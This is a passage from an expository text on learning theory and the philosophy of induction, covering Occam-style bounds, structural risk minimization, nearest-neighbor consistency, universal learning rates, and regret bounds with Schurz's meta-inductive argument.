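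These results do not show that short hypotheses are more likely to be accurate. If coin tosses fix all but 101 bits of a million-bit description in advance, 2¹⁰¹ descriptions remain possible, so 1,493 examples again suffice, although almost every hypothesis in this class is extremely long. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made this criticism in 2020 with an "anti-Occam algorithm" that selects from small classes of complex hypotheses. Judea Pearl had anticipated it in 1978, writing of similar results that "the role of *simplicity* was only incidental to the analysis". Those results depended only on the number of hypotheses, or more precisely on the number of ways they could label the data.

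Later commentators largely agree. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that the paper by Blumer and colleagues is not really about Occam's razor, despite its title. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes that Occam-style bounds explain or prove the razor. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to Herrmann, acknowledges that the original papers and an influential textbook could easily lead readers to think the theorems were meant to justify the razor.

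The computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two razors in 1999. The first is to prefer simpler hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses with equal training error because it is likely to have the lower risk. Domingos accepted the first but rejected the second, since for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is. He granted that we can be confident in a hypothesis that fits the data closely if it comes from a small class chosen in advance. But learning theory provides no way to choose that class, and we need some luck for it to contain a good hypothesis.

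### The means-ends argument

Sterkenburg accepts these objections in the 2024 paper but defends a different version of the razor, which applies to hypothesis classes and not to individual hypotheses. The first premise of the argument is that a learner must use a simple class to have the comparative guarantee and the assurance that training errors are close to risks. The second is that a learner should aim to have these guarantees. It follows that a learner should aim to keep the class simple.

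If "simple" means having a low VC dimension, the first premise is the fundamental theorem. Domingos had objected that VC dimension is a poor measure of simplicity, since the sine classifiers have only one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg replies that a class that can fit any data is complex in a natural sense. VC dimension also has the advantage that, unlike description length and the number of parameters, it does not change when we describe the same hypotheses in another way. But it does not measure the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

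The second premise is more controversial. If we followed it without limit, we would choose a class with a single hypothesis, which has the lowest possible VC dimension and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg answers that a learner always starts with some knowledge of the subject and that the class has to reflect it, so the norm is to make the class as simple as that knowledge allows. For example, someone who knows that both unripe and overripe papayas taste bad expects the tasty ones to lie in the middle of the color-softness plane, where no straight line can separate them from the rest. That person should use quadratic separators, even though the error term for 10,000 examples rises from 0.024 to 0.030 (again with C = 1 and δ = 0.05).

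This form of reasoning comes from formal learning theory, a branch of philosophy that studies which assumptions are necessary to reach a given goal. Kevin Kelly, one of its founders, compared such results to Kant's transcendental deductions. If reliable learning is possible only with a class of low VC dimension, then anyone who wants to learn reliably has a reason to state their assumptions as such a class. The argument does not assume that the world is simple, but it concerns only estimation error, so the learner has to rely entirely on their knowledge to keep approximation error low.

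Often that knowledge is too weak to single out a small class. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper therefore extends the argument to large classes that are countable unions of VC classes. The first premise is now that a learner must trade fit for simplicity to have SRM's guarantees for such a class. The second is still that the learner should aim for those guarantees, and the conclusion is that it should regularize.

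The first premise is not a theorem here. Sterkenburg's proof about ERM shows that a learner cannot simply minimize training error, but it does not rule out methods other than SRM. Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation in a footnote as a possible exception and says it is unclear whether it has comparable guarantees.

Suppose we use 5,000 examples to train ERM separately on the polynomials of each degree from 1 to 72, then choose the classifier with the lowest error on another 5,000 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 percent confidence all 72 held-out errors are within 0.029 of the corresponding risks, and this margin is the same for every degree. The chosen classifier is then almost as good as the best of the 72, and ERM's guarantee bounds how far each of these is from the best polynomial of its degree. If the highest degree on the list grows with the sample size, this method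 nonuniformly learns the class of all polynomials without an explicit penalty for complexity.

The premise therefore holds at most in a weaker form that Sterkenburg also considers, in which a learner must proceed as if it were trading fit for simplicity. A high-degree curve that merely fits noise will do badly on the held-out half, so the method often rejects the hypothesis with the lowest training error. It also excludes degrees that are too high for the sample size.

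### Whether the argument begs the question

SRM's guarantee is strongest when the best hypothesis belongs to a class with a small penalty. The choice of sequence and weights therefore seems to reflect a belief that the truth is simple, so using the guarantee to justify a preference for simplicity looks circular. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared SRM on a simple and a complex class with ERM on the union of the two. They found that SRM had the better bound if the truth lay in the simple class and the worse one if it lay in the complex class. Norton goes further and holds that appeals to simplicity only stand in for facts about the subject. In curve fitting, for instance, the order in which we try families of curves is good only if the earlier families correspond to stronger or more probable processes.

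Sterkenburg replies that regularizing is a strategy, not a claim about the world. Peter Grünwald had written in 2007 that a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". According to Sterkenburg, SRM is clever because we gain a lot if we are lucky and lose little if we are not. The table illustrates this with 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, all with equal weight. It compares SRM's error term with that of ERM on the largest class, for 10,000 examples, C = 1 and δ = 0.05.

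| VC dimension of the first class that contains the best hypothesis | SRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| 75 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

SRM has the smaller error term for the first 95 classes, and the most it can lose is about 0.002. With only two classes the effect is slight. For lines and quadratic separators with 5,000 examples, SRM gains 0.006 or loses 0.002. (Sterkenburg's own figures for this case assume VC dimensions of 4 and 5, but in the plane they are 3 and 6.)

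Sterkenburg recognizes that this does little to help someone who turned to SRM because ERM's guarantee was too weak, since SRM's guarantee is slightly weaker still in the unlucky case. The reply therefore also relies on what the learner can see after running SRM. If SRM returns a hypothesis from an early class, the penalty is small, so the hypothesis's training error is a good indication of its risk. A low training error then suggests that the learner was lucky, and a high one that the sequence was poorly chosen. A hypothesis from a late class also suggests a poor sequence. In either bad case, the learner can go "back to the drawing board".

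That last step needs more care than the paper gives it. A learner who designs a new sequence after seeing the sample and then applies SRM to the same sample loses the guarantee. To keep it, the learner needs either fresh data or a plan, made in advance, for what to try next. Such a plan amounts to a longer sequence whose later stages carry larger penalties.

The reply answers the charge of circularity for the general norm. The figures in the table hold for every D, and nobody has to believe that the truth is simple to accept the gamble. But the figures also hold for every sequence with the same VC dimensions. If we use any classifier g, however strange, to reverse labels throughout the sequence, as in the argument of Ebtekar and colleagues, all the penalties stay the same but entirely different hypotheses come first. Sterkenburg accepts this, saying that regularization is a good idea even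 with an ordering we just happen to have been given, and that the guarantees are stronger when the ordering matches the truth.

In the modulo-19 example, shifting the class of lines in every possible way produces 19¹⁷ classes of 361 functions, and every function on the 19 numbers belongs to exactly one of them. The luckiness argument applies equally to every one of these classes, so a learner who starts with the lines needs some reason to expect that the true function is at least close to a line.

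## Guarantees that hold for every distribution

SRM still needs a reason to put one class before another. Some learners use no hypothesis class at all, and yet in every learning situation their risk approaches the lowest risk that any classifier could have. Write L_D^Bayes for that lowest risk, the risk of the Bayes optimal predictor. An algorithm A is universally consistent if, for every D,

$$\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}[L_D(A(S))]\;\to\;L_D^{\text{Bayes}}\qquad\text{as } m\to\infty.$$

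This looks much like the unconditional guarantee, which no algorithm can satisfy on an infinite domain.

### Averaging over neighbors

In 1977, Charles Stone proved that the k-nearest-neighbor rule is universally consistent when instances have a finite number d of numerical features. The number k of neighbors that vote must grow without limit as the sample size m grows, but slowly enough that k/m goes to zero. Taking k to be about √m satisfies both conditions.

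Let η(x) be the probability that instance x has label 1. The rule estimates η(x) by the share of 1s among the neighbors of x and predicts 1 if that share is above 1/2. If k stays fixed as the sample grows, this estimate remains noisy. Suppose every papaya is tasty with probability 0.8, whatever its color and softness. The lowest possible risk is 0.2, but a learner with k = 1 copies the label of a single fruit and has a risk of 0.32, however large the sample. The risk is 0.262 for k = 3 and 0.207 for k = 11. If k is instead a fixed share of the sample, the neighbors don't get closer as the sample grows, and the estimate averages over fruits with different probabilities of being tasty.

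Close neighbors are informative only if η does not vary too much between them, but Stone's theorem does not assume this. The proof, set out in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020), uses the fact that for any D and any ε > 0, η, like every measurable function, is continuous on some set of instances with probability above 1−ε. Once the sample is large enough, neighbors within this set have similar values of η. The remaining difficulty is that instances outside the set, though rare, might turn up as neighbors very often.

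With finitely many features, this cannot happen. In the color-softness plane, one papaya can be the nearest neighbor of at most six others, because if two of them lay in directions less than 60 degrees apart, the farther one would be closer to the other than to the first papaya. In general, an instance is among the k nearest neighbors of at most a constant times k others, where the constant depends only on d. So on average, exceptional instances make up at most a constant times ε of all neighbors, and we can make ε as small as we like.

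*Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse* (2011) points out that Stone's theorem fails in an infinite-dimensional space, where one point can be the nearest neighbor of any number of others. For example, the points one unit from the origin along each axis are all √2 apart, so the origin is the nearest neighbor of every one of them. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states that other rules are universally consistent in much more general spaces, and that structural risk minimization (SRM) can also achieve universal consistency.

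### The order of the quantifiers

The difference from the unconditional guarantee lies in when the sample size is fixed:

- Unconditional guarantee: there is an algorithm such that, for every accuracy, some sample size is enough for every D.
- Universal consistency: there is an algorithm such that, for every accuracy and every D, some sample size is enough.

For each sample size, the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem gives a distribution D on which the learner does badly, but D can change with the sample size. Suppose the color-softness plane is a chessboard of 10¹⁰ equally likely squares, with tasty papayas on the white squares and bad ones on the black. After 10⁸ tastings, nearly all squares are still empty, and a learner that uses the √m nearest neighbors does about as well as guessing. After 10²⁴ tastings, the neighbors nearly always come from the right square, and the learner's risk is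 close to zero. On a fine enough chessboard even 10²⁴ tastings would be too few, but a larger sample would again bring the risk close to zero.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that every data-only algorithm does badly in some situation where another does well. This claim has to be about finite samples, because the nearest-neighbor rule with k = √m is a data-only algorithm that eventually reaches the lowest risk for every distribution.

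### Arbitrarily slow learning

*Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) shows that no rule can guarantee a rate of convergence for every distribution D, even though this would be a weaker guarantee than a known sample size. For any rule and any sequence a₁, a₂, … of positive numbers that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a D for which the rule's excess risk is above a_m for infinitely many m. So no rule has an excess risk of at most C/m for every D, or even the slower rate C/ln m, where only the constant C depends on D. A later version of the theorem gives an excess risk of at least a_m at every sample size, provided the sequence never increases and starts at 1/16 or below. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that the same D works for all sample sizes here, whereas in minimax bounds the bad distribution changes with m.

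The construction uses infinitely many kinds of papaya, numbered from the most common to the rarest, and the kind determines the taste. After m tastings the learner has tried at most m kinds, so the untasted kinds make up at least as large a share of the fruit as the kinds numbered above m. Suppose the kinds numbered above m make up a share of 1/log₂(m+2). This share is still 5 percent after a million tastings and 2.5 percent after a trillion. If fair coin tosses decide which kinds are tasty, any learner misjudges half of the fruit of untasted kinds on average, so its average error is at least half this share. Halving this lower bound requires squaring the number of tastings. Learning is even slower if the distribution has a longer tail.

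This shows only that each sample size has a bad labeling, but the theorem needs one labeling that is bad at every sample size. The proof therefore chooses the frequencies so that the kinds after the m-th have a total probability of at least 8a_m and no single kind makes up much of that total. The chance that the learner's risk is below 2a_m is then at most e^(−2m). Over all m, these chances sum to less than 0.16. So for some labeling, the risk stays at or above 2a_m at every sample size with probability at least 0.84, which makes the expected risk greater than a_m.

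Devroye concluded that any result about the rate of convergence must use assumptions about the distribution. Assumptions about the instances alone are not enough. Even if softness is spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, we can cut the scale into intervals whose lengths equal the frequencies above and give each interval one label. Requiring η to be a smooth curve is also not enough if the curve can become arbitrarily steep toward one end of the scale.

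### The price of a known rate

A standard assumption that does give a rate is that η is Lipschitz, which limits its steepness. For some constant C and all instances x and x′,

$$|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\leq C\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Suppose also that all features lie in a bounded range. The nearest-neighbor rule picks the less probable label for x only if its estimate and η(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and the mistake then costs at most twice the difference between them. That difference has two sources. The average of k labels is noisy, by at most 1/(2√k) on average. The neighbors are also some distance away. A cube that holds a share k/m of the whole volume has sides of length proportional to (k/m)^(1/d), and the average distance to the neighbors is of at most this order. Hence

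$$\mathbf{E}[L_D(A(S))]-L_D^{\text{Bayes}}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}+2C\,c_d\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1/d},$$

where c_d depends only on the number and range of the features. The two terms shrink at the same rate if k is proportional to m^(2/(d+2)), and the excess risk is then of order m^(−1/(d+2)).

With one feature that runs from 0 to 1 and C = 1, 216,000 papayas and k = 900 are enough to bound the expected excess risk by 0.05 for every D that satisfies the assumption. Tightening the bound takes far more data when there are more features. Halving it takes 8 times as many examples with one feature, 16 times with two, 4,096 times with ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ times with a hundred. For a class of finite VC dimension, halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

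No other rule can improve on this order over all Lipschitz functions. We can divide the space into r^(−d) cells of width r and let η be slightly above or below 1/2 in each cell, by an amount proportional to r. Determining whether η is above or below 1/2 takes on the order of 1/r² examples per cell, as in the lower bound for agnostic learning, so all the cells together require on the order of r^(−(d+2)) examples.

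The guarantee of a known rate for the nearest-neighbor rule therefore depends on a model, the set of distributions whose η has a steepness of at most C. The learner cannot verify from a sample that the distribution belongs to this set, because η could always jump between the observed points. A learner who knows that η is Lipschitz but does not know C knows the order of the rate, but not how many examples are enough.

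### A separate learning curve for each distribution

Even when no single sample size works for all distributions, a guarantee can still give a rate for each distribution separately. Antos and Lugosi observed that the usual minimax lower bounds do not describe how the error falls for a fixed distribution, since the distribution that makes the error large may differ for each sample size m. Even if the best uniform rate is 1/m, the risk might fall exponentially for each distribution D.

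Bousquet and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory for the realizable case. They call a class H learnable at rate R if there is an algorithm A such that, for every D under which H contains hypotheses with risk arbitrarily close to zero, there are constants C, c > 0 with

$$\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}[L_D(A(S))]\;\leq\;C\,R(cm)\qquad\text{for all } m.$$

The constants may depend on D. They proved that every class of at least three hypotheses has one of exactly three optimal rates.

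The first rate is exponential, e^(−m), and every finite class has it. If ε is the smallest positive risk of any hypothesis in H, the chance that some hypothesis with positive risk fits all m examples is at most |H|(1−ε)^m. The second rate is linear, 1/m, and applies to softness cutoffs on a continuous scale, for example. In the third case, which includes the class of all classifiers on an infinite domain, learning is arbitrarily slow.

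A guessing game distinguishes the first two cases. In each round, an opponent names an instance, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. At least one hypothesis in H must agree with all the labels declared so far, and the game ends when the opponent can't satisfy this rule. The rate is exponential exactly when the learner has a strategy that guarantees the game ends. Suppose the cutoffs are whole numbers, and fruit at or above the cutoff is tasty. The learner first predicts "not tasty", and the opponent declares the fruit tasty. If its softness is 1,000, only about a thousand cutoffs remain, and predicting the label that most of them give ends the game within about ten more rounds. With cutoffs on a continuous scale, the opponent can always name a point between two remaining cutoffs, so the game can go on forever. A similar game, in which the opponent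 names k instances in round k, distinguishes the linear rate from arbitrarily slow learning.

A class can have an exponential rate without being PAC learnable. In an example adapted from Bousquet and colleagues, there are infinitely many markets, and the k-th market sells k kinds of papaya found nowhere else. H contains every hypothesis whose tasty kinds all come from a single market. H shatters the kinds in each market, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for every D. But a learner can label a kind tasty exactly when its sample includes a tasty papaya of that kind. It then errs only on tasty kinds missing from the sample. For any given D there are finitely many tasty kinds, and the chance of missing each one falls exponentially as the sample grows.

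This learner is a form of ERM, because its hypothesis fits the sample perfectly. Another form of ERM chooses badly among the hypotheses that fit. If every papaya tasted so far was bad, it picks a market and predicts that all untasted kinds there are tasty. Suppose that no papaya is tasty and that an eighth of the fruit comes from a market with 100 million equally common kinds. After 100 million tastings, about 88 percent of those kinds are still untasted, and this learner can have a risk of 0.11. We can make its risk fall as slowly as we like by adding suitable markets. In PAC learning, by contrast, every form of ERM succeeds whenever any learner does.

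Two later works extend the theory to agnostic learning, where the curve shows excess risk over the best hypothesis in H. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) found the rates that ERM achieves even with the worst tie-breaking: e^(−m) for finite classes, o(m^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse for the rest. Here o(m^(−1/2)) means that the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√m for each D, but no particular faster rate covers every D. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* gives the rates of the best learners. One of them is e^(−o(m)), meaning that any rate slower than exponential, however slightly, is achievable.

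| Class | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | e^(−m) |
| Whole-number cutoffs | e^(−m) | 1/m | e^(−o(m)) | o(m^(−1/2)) |
| Cutoffs on a continuous scale | 1/m | 1/m | o(m^(−1/2)) | o(m^(−1/2)) |
| Tasty kinds from one market | e^(−m) | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(m)) | arbitrarily slow |
| All classifiers, infinite domain | arbitrarily slow | may never converge | arbitrarily slow | may never converge |

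For finite classes, the uniform agnostic rate is 1/√m because the worst-case distribution can change with the sample size m, with the errors of the best two hypotheses getting closer together as m grows. For a fixed distribution D, the gap between their errors is also fixed, so the chance that ERM picks the worse one falls exponentially with m, as it did for the green papayas on the simplified island.

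Not every class becomes easier to learn when the distribution is fixed. Bousquet and colleagues report a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi that, for each d, some class of VC dimension d stays hard. For any learner, there is a distribution D on which its risk exceeds a constant times d/m for infinitely many m.

These rates describe the shape of the learning curve, but the learner cannot use them to decide when to stop. For a finite class of 1,000 hypotheses, bringing the bound |H|(1−ε)^m down to 0.01 takes 110 examples if ε is 0.1 but 11.5 million if ε is one in a million, and the learner does not know ε. It can use the PAC bound instead when the class is finite, but the market class has no such bound.

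### A bound that does not mention the model

*Overfitting has a limitation* presents a 2025 bound on the gap between the risk and the empirical error of the learner's hypothesis. The paper calls the bound "model-independent" because it does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class. The algorithm must be deterministic and ignore the order of the examples. The possible examples must form a countable set, which is true of anything a computer can store.

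The bound depends on the Rényi entropy of D. Writing D(z) for the probability of a labeled example z, this is

$$H_\alpha(D)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_z D(z)^\alpha,\qquad 0\leq\alpha<1,$$

with the ordinary Shannon entropy as the limit for α = 1. We can read e^(H_α) as an effective number of different examples. It equals N if there are N equally common ones, and for α > 0 it is smaller if some are more common than others. Let κ(m) be the smallest value of m^α e^((1−α)H_α(D)) over all α from 0 to 1. For errors counted as 0 or 1, with probability at least 1−δ,

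$$L_D(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{\Big(\kappa(m)+\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{2}\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\Big)\Big(3\ln m+\ln\tfrac{6\pi}{\delta}\Big)+\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

This is small only when m is much larger than κ(m). κ(m) is at least the expected number of different examples in the sample, and the chance that a new example is missing from the sample is at most κ(m)/m. So the bound is informative only where nearly every new example repeats one in the sample. Even a learner that memorizes everything has a small gap there, because few of the examples it is tested on are missing from its sample.

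The assumption is therefore now about the distribution rather than the hypothesis class. Suppose that an instance has 40 yes-or-no features, that all combinations are equally common and that the features determine the label. With 99 percent confidence, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ examples. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses fixed in advance, 611 examples are enough. The bound is loose even when the entropy is very low. The simplified island has only eight possible labeled examples, yet the bound is still 0.67 for 5,000 papayas and 0.21 for a million.

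A small gap implies a low risk only if the empirical error is also low. The theorem covers ERM, but it also covers anti-ERM and a learner that always returns the same bad hypothesis. The learner usually can't evaluate the bound either. *Overfitting has a limitation* concedes that a reliable estimate of the entropy takes at least as much data as successful learning. For some distributions, such as the papayas with a tail of 1/log₂(m+2), the entropy is infinite and the bound is useless.

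The paper's own no-free-lunch theorem confirms that the entropy matters. For any n₀, any algorithm and any sample size up to n₀, there is a data distribution for which e^(H_α) of the instances is at most 2n₀ and some labeling has zero risk, but the algorithm's expected risk is at least 1/4. The proof applies the textbook theorem to 2n₀ equally common instances. Someone who knows only that H_α is at most h therefore needs roughly e^h examples to guarantee an expected risk below 1/4. Because the distribution in the proof is uniform, the theorem does not show that every uneven distribution with the same entropy is equally hard.

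The table lists the order of the quantifiers for a given accuracy and confidence. All of these guarantees also assume i.i.d. data.

| Guarantee | Order of quantifiers | What must be assumed | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | some A, some m, every D | a finite domain | Yes |
| Comparative, for a class H | some A, some m, every D | finite VC dimension; for usefulness, a good hypothesis in H | Yes |
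| Universal consistency | some A, every D, some m | for nearest neighbors, finitely many features | No |
| Lipschitz rate | some A, some m, every D with steepness at most C | the value of C and a bounded range of features | Yes |
| Universal rate, for a class H | some A, every D, some constants, every m | a class that allows the rate; in the realizable case, risks in H arbitrarily close to zero | No |
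| Rényi entropy bound (gap only) | some m, every symmetric A, every D below an entropy limit | the entropy limit | Yes, if the limit is known |

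## Comparison with a pool of predictors, up to all computable ones

If the data are not i.i.d., later data need not resemble earlier data, so there may be no fixed distribution D and no risk to bound. We can still compare a learner with other predictors on whatever sequence occurs. The learner's regret against a predictor is the learner's total loss on the sequence minus the predictor's. Some learners keep their regret small against every predictor in a chosen pool on every possible sequence, even one that an opponent designs to mislead them.

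### Mixing forecasts

Suppose that every morning the learner uses the record of earlier bowls to forecast the probability that the next one will be tasty (1) rather than bad (0). If the learner assigned probability p to the actual outcome, the log loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit either way, while a forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits if the bowl is tasty and 3.3 bits if it is bad.

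Write ν(x) for the product of the probabilities that a predictor ν gave to the successive outcomes in a sequence x. The predictor's total loss is then L(ν, x) = log₂(1/ν(x)). Now take a pool of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1. The mixture ξ gives x the probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x). No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for each i, and therefore

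$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)=\log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\leq\;\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Sterkenburg (2026) gives this short proof in *Solomonoff Induction*, and it requires no assumption about x. With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, on any sequence of any length. If the best predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the actual outcome on each of 10,000 mornings, it loses 1,520 bits in total, and the mixture loses at most 1,530.

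Each day, the mixture forecasts with the weighted average of its members' forecasts. After each outcome, it multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose there are two predictors with equal weights, one that always gives "tasty" a probability of 0.9 and one that always gives it 0.5. The first forecast is 0.70. After a tasty bowl, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, so the next forecast is 0.76.

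Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that this is Bayes's rule applied to predictors. Bayes optimality, however, concerns the average loss over data drawn from the prior, whereas the regret bound holds for every individual sequence, even if no predictor in the pool describes how the data were generated.

For some pools, no forecaster can improve on the 10-bit guarantee. Suppose each of the 1,024 predictors is certain of a different sequence of outcomes for the next ten mornings. Whichever sequence occurs, one predictor has no loss. But any forecaster must divide a total probability of 1 among the 1,024 sequences, so it gives at least one of them 1/1,024 or less and loses at least 10 bits if that sequence occurs. The mixture forecasts 1/2 every morning, whatever happened on earlier ones. Because the pool covers every possible sequence, the guarantee is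 true but uninformative, as it would be for the class of all classifiers.

### Other ways of counting errors

Similar guarantees exist for other loss functions. Suppose that the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that an average of several forecasts never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. An example is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The learner gives each predictor a weight proportional to e^(−η·(its total loss so far)), for some learning rate η, and forecasts the weighted average. With N predictors, T rounds and a suitable η,

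$$L_{\text{learner}}\;\leq\;\min_i L_i+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

To prove this, let W be the sum of e^(−ηLᵢ) over the pool, where Lᵢ is the total loss of predictor i so far. W starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−η·min Lᵢ), since the best predictor alone contributes that much. In each round, W changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss of predictor i in that round. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(η²/8) times e raised to minus η times the weighted average loss. Convexity makes the learner's own loss no higher than that weighted average. Multiplying over all T rounds gives

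$$e^{-\eta\min_i L_i}\;\leq\;N\,e^{-\eta L_{\text{learner}}+T\eta^2/8},$$

so the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8. Choosing η = √(8 ln N/T) completes the proof. A learner who does not know T in advance can let η shrink as the rounds go by, and Sterkenburg notes that the bound stays of the same order.

Divided by T, the regret bound is √(ln N/(2T)), the same expression as in ERM's bound for N hypotheses and T examples. The regret bound does not require i.i.d. data, but it compares losses on outcomes that have already occurred, whereas the ERM bound limits errors on new instances.

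The table gives the bounds on total regret for 1,024 predictors and 10,000 mornings. For squared error, the learner has to combine the forecasts by a slightly different rule.

| Loss | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 10 bits |
| Squared error | 3.5 |
| Absolute error | 186 |
| Number of mistakes, if every forecast must be 0 or 1 | no useful bound |

The last row is different because the learner must predict either 0 or 1 and cannot choose a value in between. Suppose the pool includes the rules "always tasty" and "always bad". An opponent who knows the learner's rule can make the learner wrong on all 10,000 mornings, but one of the two constant rules is then right on at least 5,000. Choosing the prediction by a biased coin toss restores the bound of 186 for the expected number of mistakes. Schurz objects that this assumes the outcomes do not depend on the toss. He prefers a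 group of learners who each predict 0 or 1 and whose average prediction is close to the weighted mean.

Copying the predictor with the best record can also fail. If the learner follows "always tasty" whenever the two constant rules are tied, including at the start, and the bowls alternate between bad and tasty, starting with a bad one, then the learner is wrong every morning, while each constant rule is wrong only half the time.

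### Schurz's argument from success

Schurz uses these bounds to revive an idea from the 1930s by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. His inductive method predicts that the frequency observed so far will continue. If the frequency of tasty bowls settles to a limit, this method finds it, and he thought no method could succeed otherwise.

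The second claim is false. Suppose one tasty bowl comes first, then two bad ones, four tasty ones, eight bad ones and so on. The share of tasty bowls swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, yet someone who knows the doubling pattern predicts every bowl correctly. Reichenbach replied that induction would notice such a person's success. As Sterkenburg explains, he never made this precise, and Schurz does so by separating two levels. Object-induction predicts events from past events. Meta-induction weights methods of prediction by their past success. The argument then has two steps:

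1. The regret bounds prove that meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, meaning those whose forecasts the learner can use. On every sequence, it does almost as well as the best of them.
2. Experience shows that inductive methods have so far done better than their rivals. Meta-induction therefore favors inductive methods now.

In lecture slides, Schurz denies that this is circular, because the first step does not rely on the past success of induction. He also rejects the counterexample of a clairvoyant whose forecasts nobody can obtain, because he holds that inaccessible methods are "epistemically irrelevant". In the second step, he claims only that inductive methods have often been significantly more successful than other methods and that the reverse has not happened. He allows that there may have been times when no method succeeded.

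The strength of the first step depends on how the learner sets the weights. Schurz's original proposal weights each method by the learner's regret against it and gives no weight to methods that have done worse than the learner. Sterkenburg gives the proposal's regret bound as √(N/T) per round for N methods and T rounds. With 1,024 methods and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.32, compared with 0.019 for exponential weights.

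### What optimality licenses

Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument may come closer to justifying induction than any before it, but he finds gaps in the second step. One is that philosophers disagree about what the inductive method is. He suggests identifying it with the scientific method, whatever exactly that consists of, and its rivals with such things as horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues.

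Having the best record is also not enough. Suppose science is pooled with 1,023 other methods, all with equal starting weights, and its total log loss is 8 bits lower than that of each rival. Science then has by far the largest weight, but only 20 percent of the total, so the rivals together could outweigh it. With a lead of 20 bits, it would have 99.9 percent. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that science is far ahead, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether its lead is that large.

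Even then, he argues, the weights justify following science's next prediction, not following science from now on, because a rival could overtake it later. A guarantee about the long run alone would not justify even the next prediction. A learner can make arbitrary forecasts for a million mornings, then switch to an optimal method, and its average regret will still go to zero. Ruling this out requires bounds for finite times, like those above.

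Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a meta-inductive method intended to justify generalizations as well as predictions about the near future. The regret bounds alone give no support to a generalization, which is a claim about all later outcomes, because the bounds hold whether a sequence stays regular or its pattern breaks tomorrow.

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimal methods do not generally exist for infinite pools. This does not defeat Schurz's argument as it stands, since people have proposed only finitely many methods. But people keep inventing new ones, and Sterkenburg argues in a companion paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that works for an expanding pool.

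For log loss, the guarantee can be extended to such pools, but it is weaker for methods that arrive later. A learner can reserve a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for the k-th method to arrive, since these weights never sum to more than 1. If the learner adjusts each method's weight only from its arrival onward, the learner's regret against the k-th method from then on is at most log₂(k(k+1)) bits. That is about 20 bits for the thousandth method and 40 for the millionth. No single bound covers all future methods, because 2ⁿ predictors can force a regret of n bits, as the example of the ten mornings showed for n = 10.

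Wolpert does not dispute the regret bounds, but classifies meta-induction as one of many "free lunches" that come from correlations between the errors of different algorithms. The bounds are compatible with the no-free-lunch average. If all sequences of 10,000 bowls are equally probable, every method, including meta-induction, has an expected absolute error of 5,000. The luckiest of 1,024 independent guessers will have an error of about 4,840, and the bound adds 186, which limits the learner's error to about 5,026. The learner's advantage lies in how its errors correlate with those of others, since its total error can never exceed that of any pool member by more than 186, while a member's can exceed the learner's by thousands.

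Wolpert also objects that experiments in statistical physics contradict the prior he ascribes to Schurz. This does not affect the first step of Schurz's argument, because a bound that holds on every sequence does not require averaging over sequences.

Schurz's argument also does not explain why induction has worked so well. The philosopher Igor Douven made this point and offered an explanation based on computer simulations. Sterkenburg argues in a 2025 paper that the simulations do not answer the question Schurz's argument leaves open.

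### Putting every program in the pool

A pool containing every possible method would never need to expand. People can use only methods they can carry out, and these are usually taken to be the ones a computer program could carry out, even though nature may produce sequences that no computer could generate. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each can have a positive weight.

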